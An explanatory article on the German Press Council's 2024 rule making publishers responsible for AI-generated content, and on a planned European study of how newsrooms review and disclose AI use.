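A press council may not ask whether anyone reviewed an AI-written article. In September 2024 the German Press Council added two sentences to its code that make publishers responsible for all their editorial content, including AI-generated content. According to Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024), the council saw no need for a labelling duty and judges complaints without considering what tools anyone used. It could reprimand a newspaper for misreporting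 a vote, but if the report was accurate, a complaint that nobody had checked it would probably fail.

### Asking the newsrooms

The first study designed around the new rule, described in the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), works within these limits. It uses no AI detectors and draws no conclusions from an article's style, because the Center considers findings based on detection indefensible. That judgment is harsher than the latest results for English justify, but this makes little difference to the study because it is about review and responsibility, neither of which can be seen in the text.

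For each country, the researchers record which authority supervises the rule, whether it has issued guidance and how a member of the public can complain. For each news outlet, they record what anyone can see, such as an AI policy, a named editor or a notice on an article, and archive a copy of the page. Then they survey and interview the newsrooms about what happens before publication, including whether the reviewer has the power to reject a text and when the outlet thinks the exemption applies.

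The Center considers the comparison between the second and third kinds its main contribution. If a newspaper's website promises only "human oversight" but its editor can describe in an interview who opens the minutes and when, the newspaper has a good procedure and explains it poorly. If the website describes its oversight eloquently but the editor is vague, the website's description is advertising. The Center can't verify the interviews, so it will report them as the newsrooms' own descriptions. Taking part is voluntary, so the outlets with the weakest procedures are probably the least likely to answer.

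The study also warns against drawing strong conclusions from its observations. Having no AI policy is not illegal, an article without a notice may have been written by a person, and an outlet that labels many articles may have excellent editors. The study will therefore not accuse any organisation of breaking the rule.

The work began with a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, with two researchers examining each one independently. If the method holds up, the Center proposes to extend it to ten EU countries. In each, it would study public broadcasters, leading private titles, state-aligned media, local papers and a news agency. Its first report, scheduled for November 2026, is to cover the regulators and what outlets publish about their own arrangements. Most of the interviews are to follow in 2027, along with repeat visits to the same outlets.
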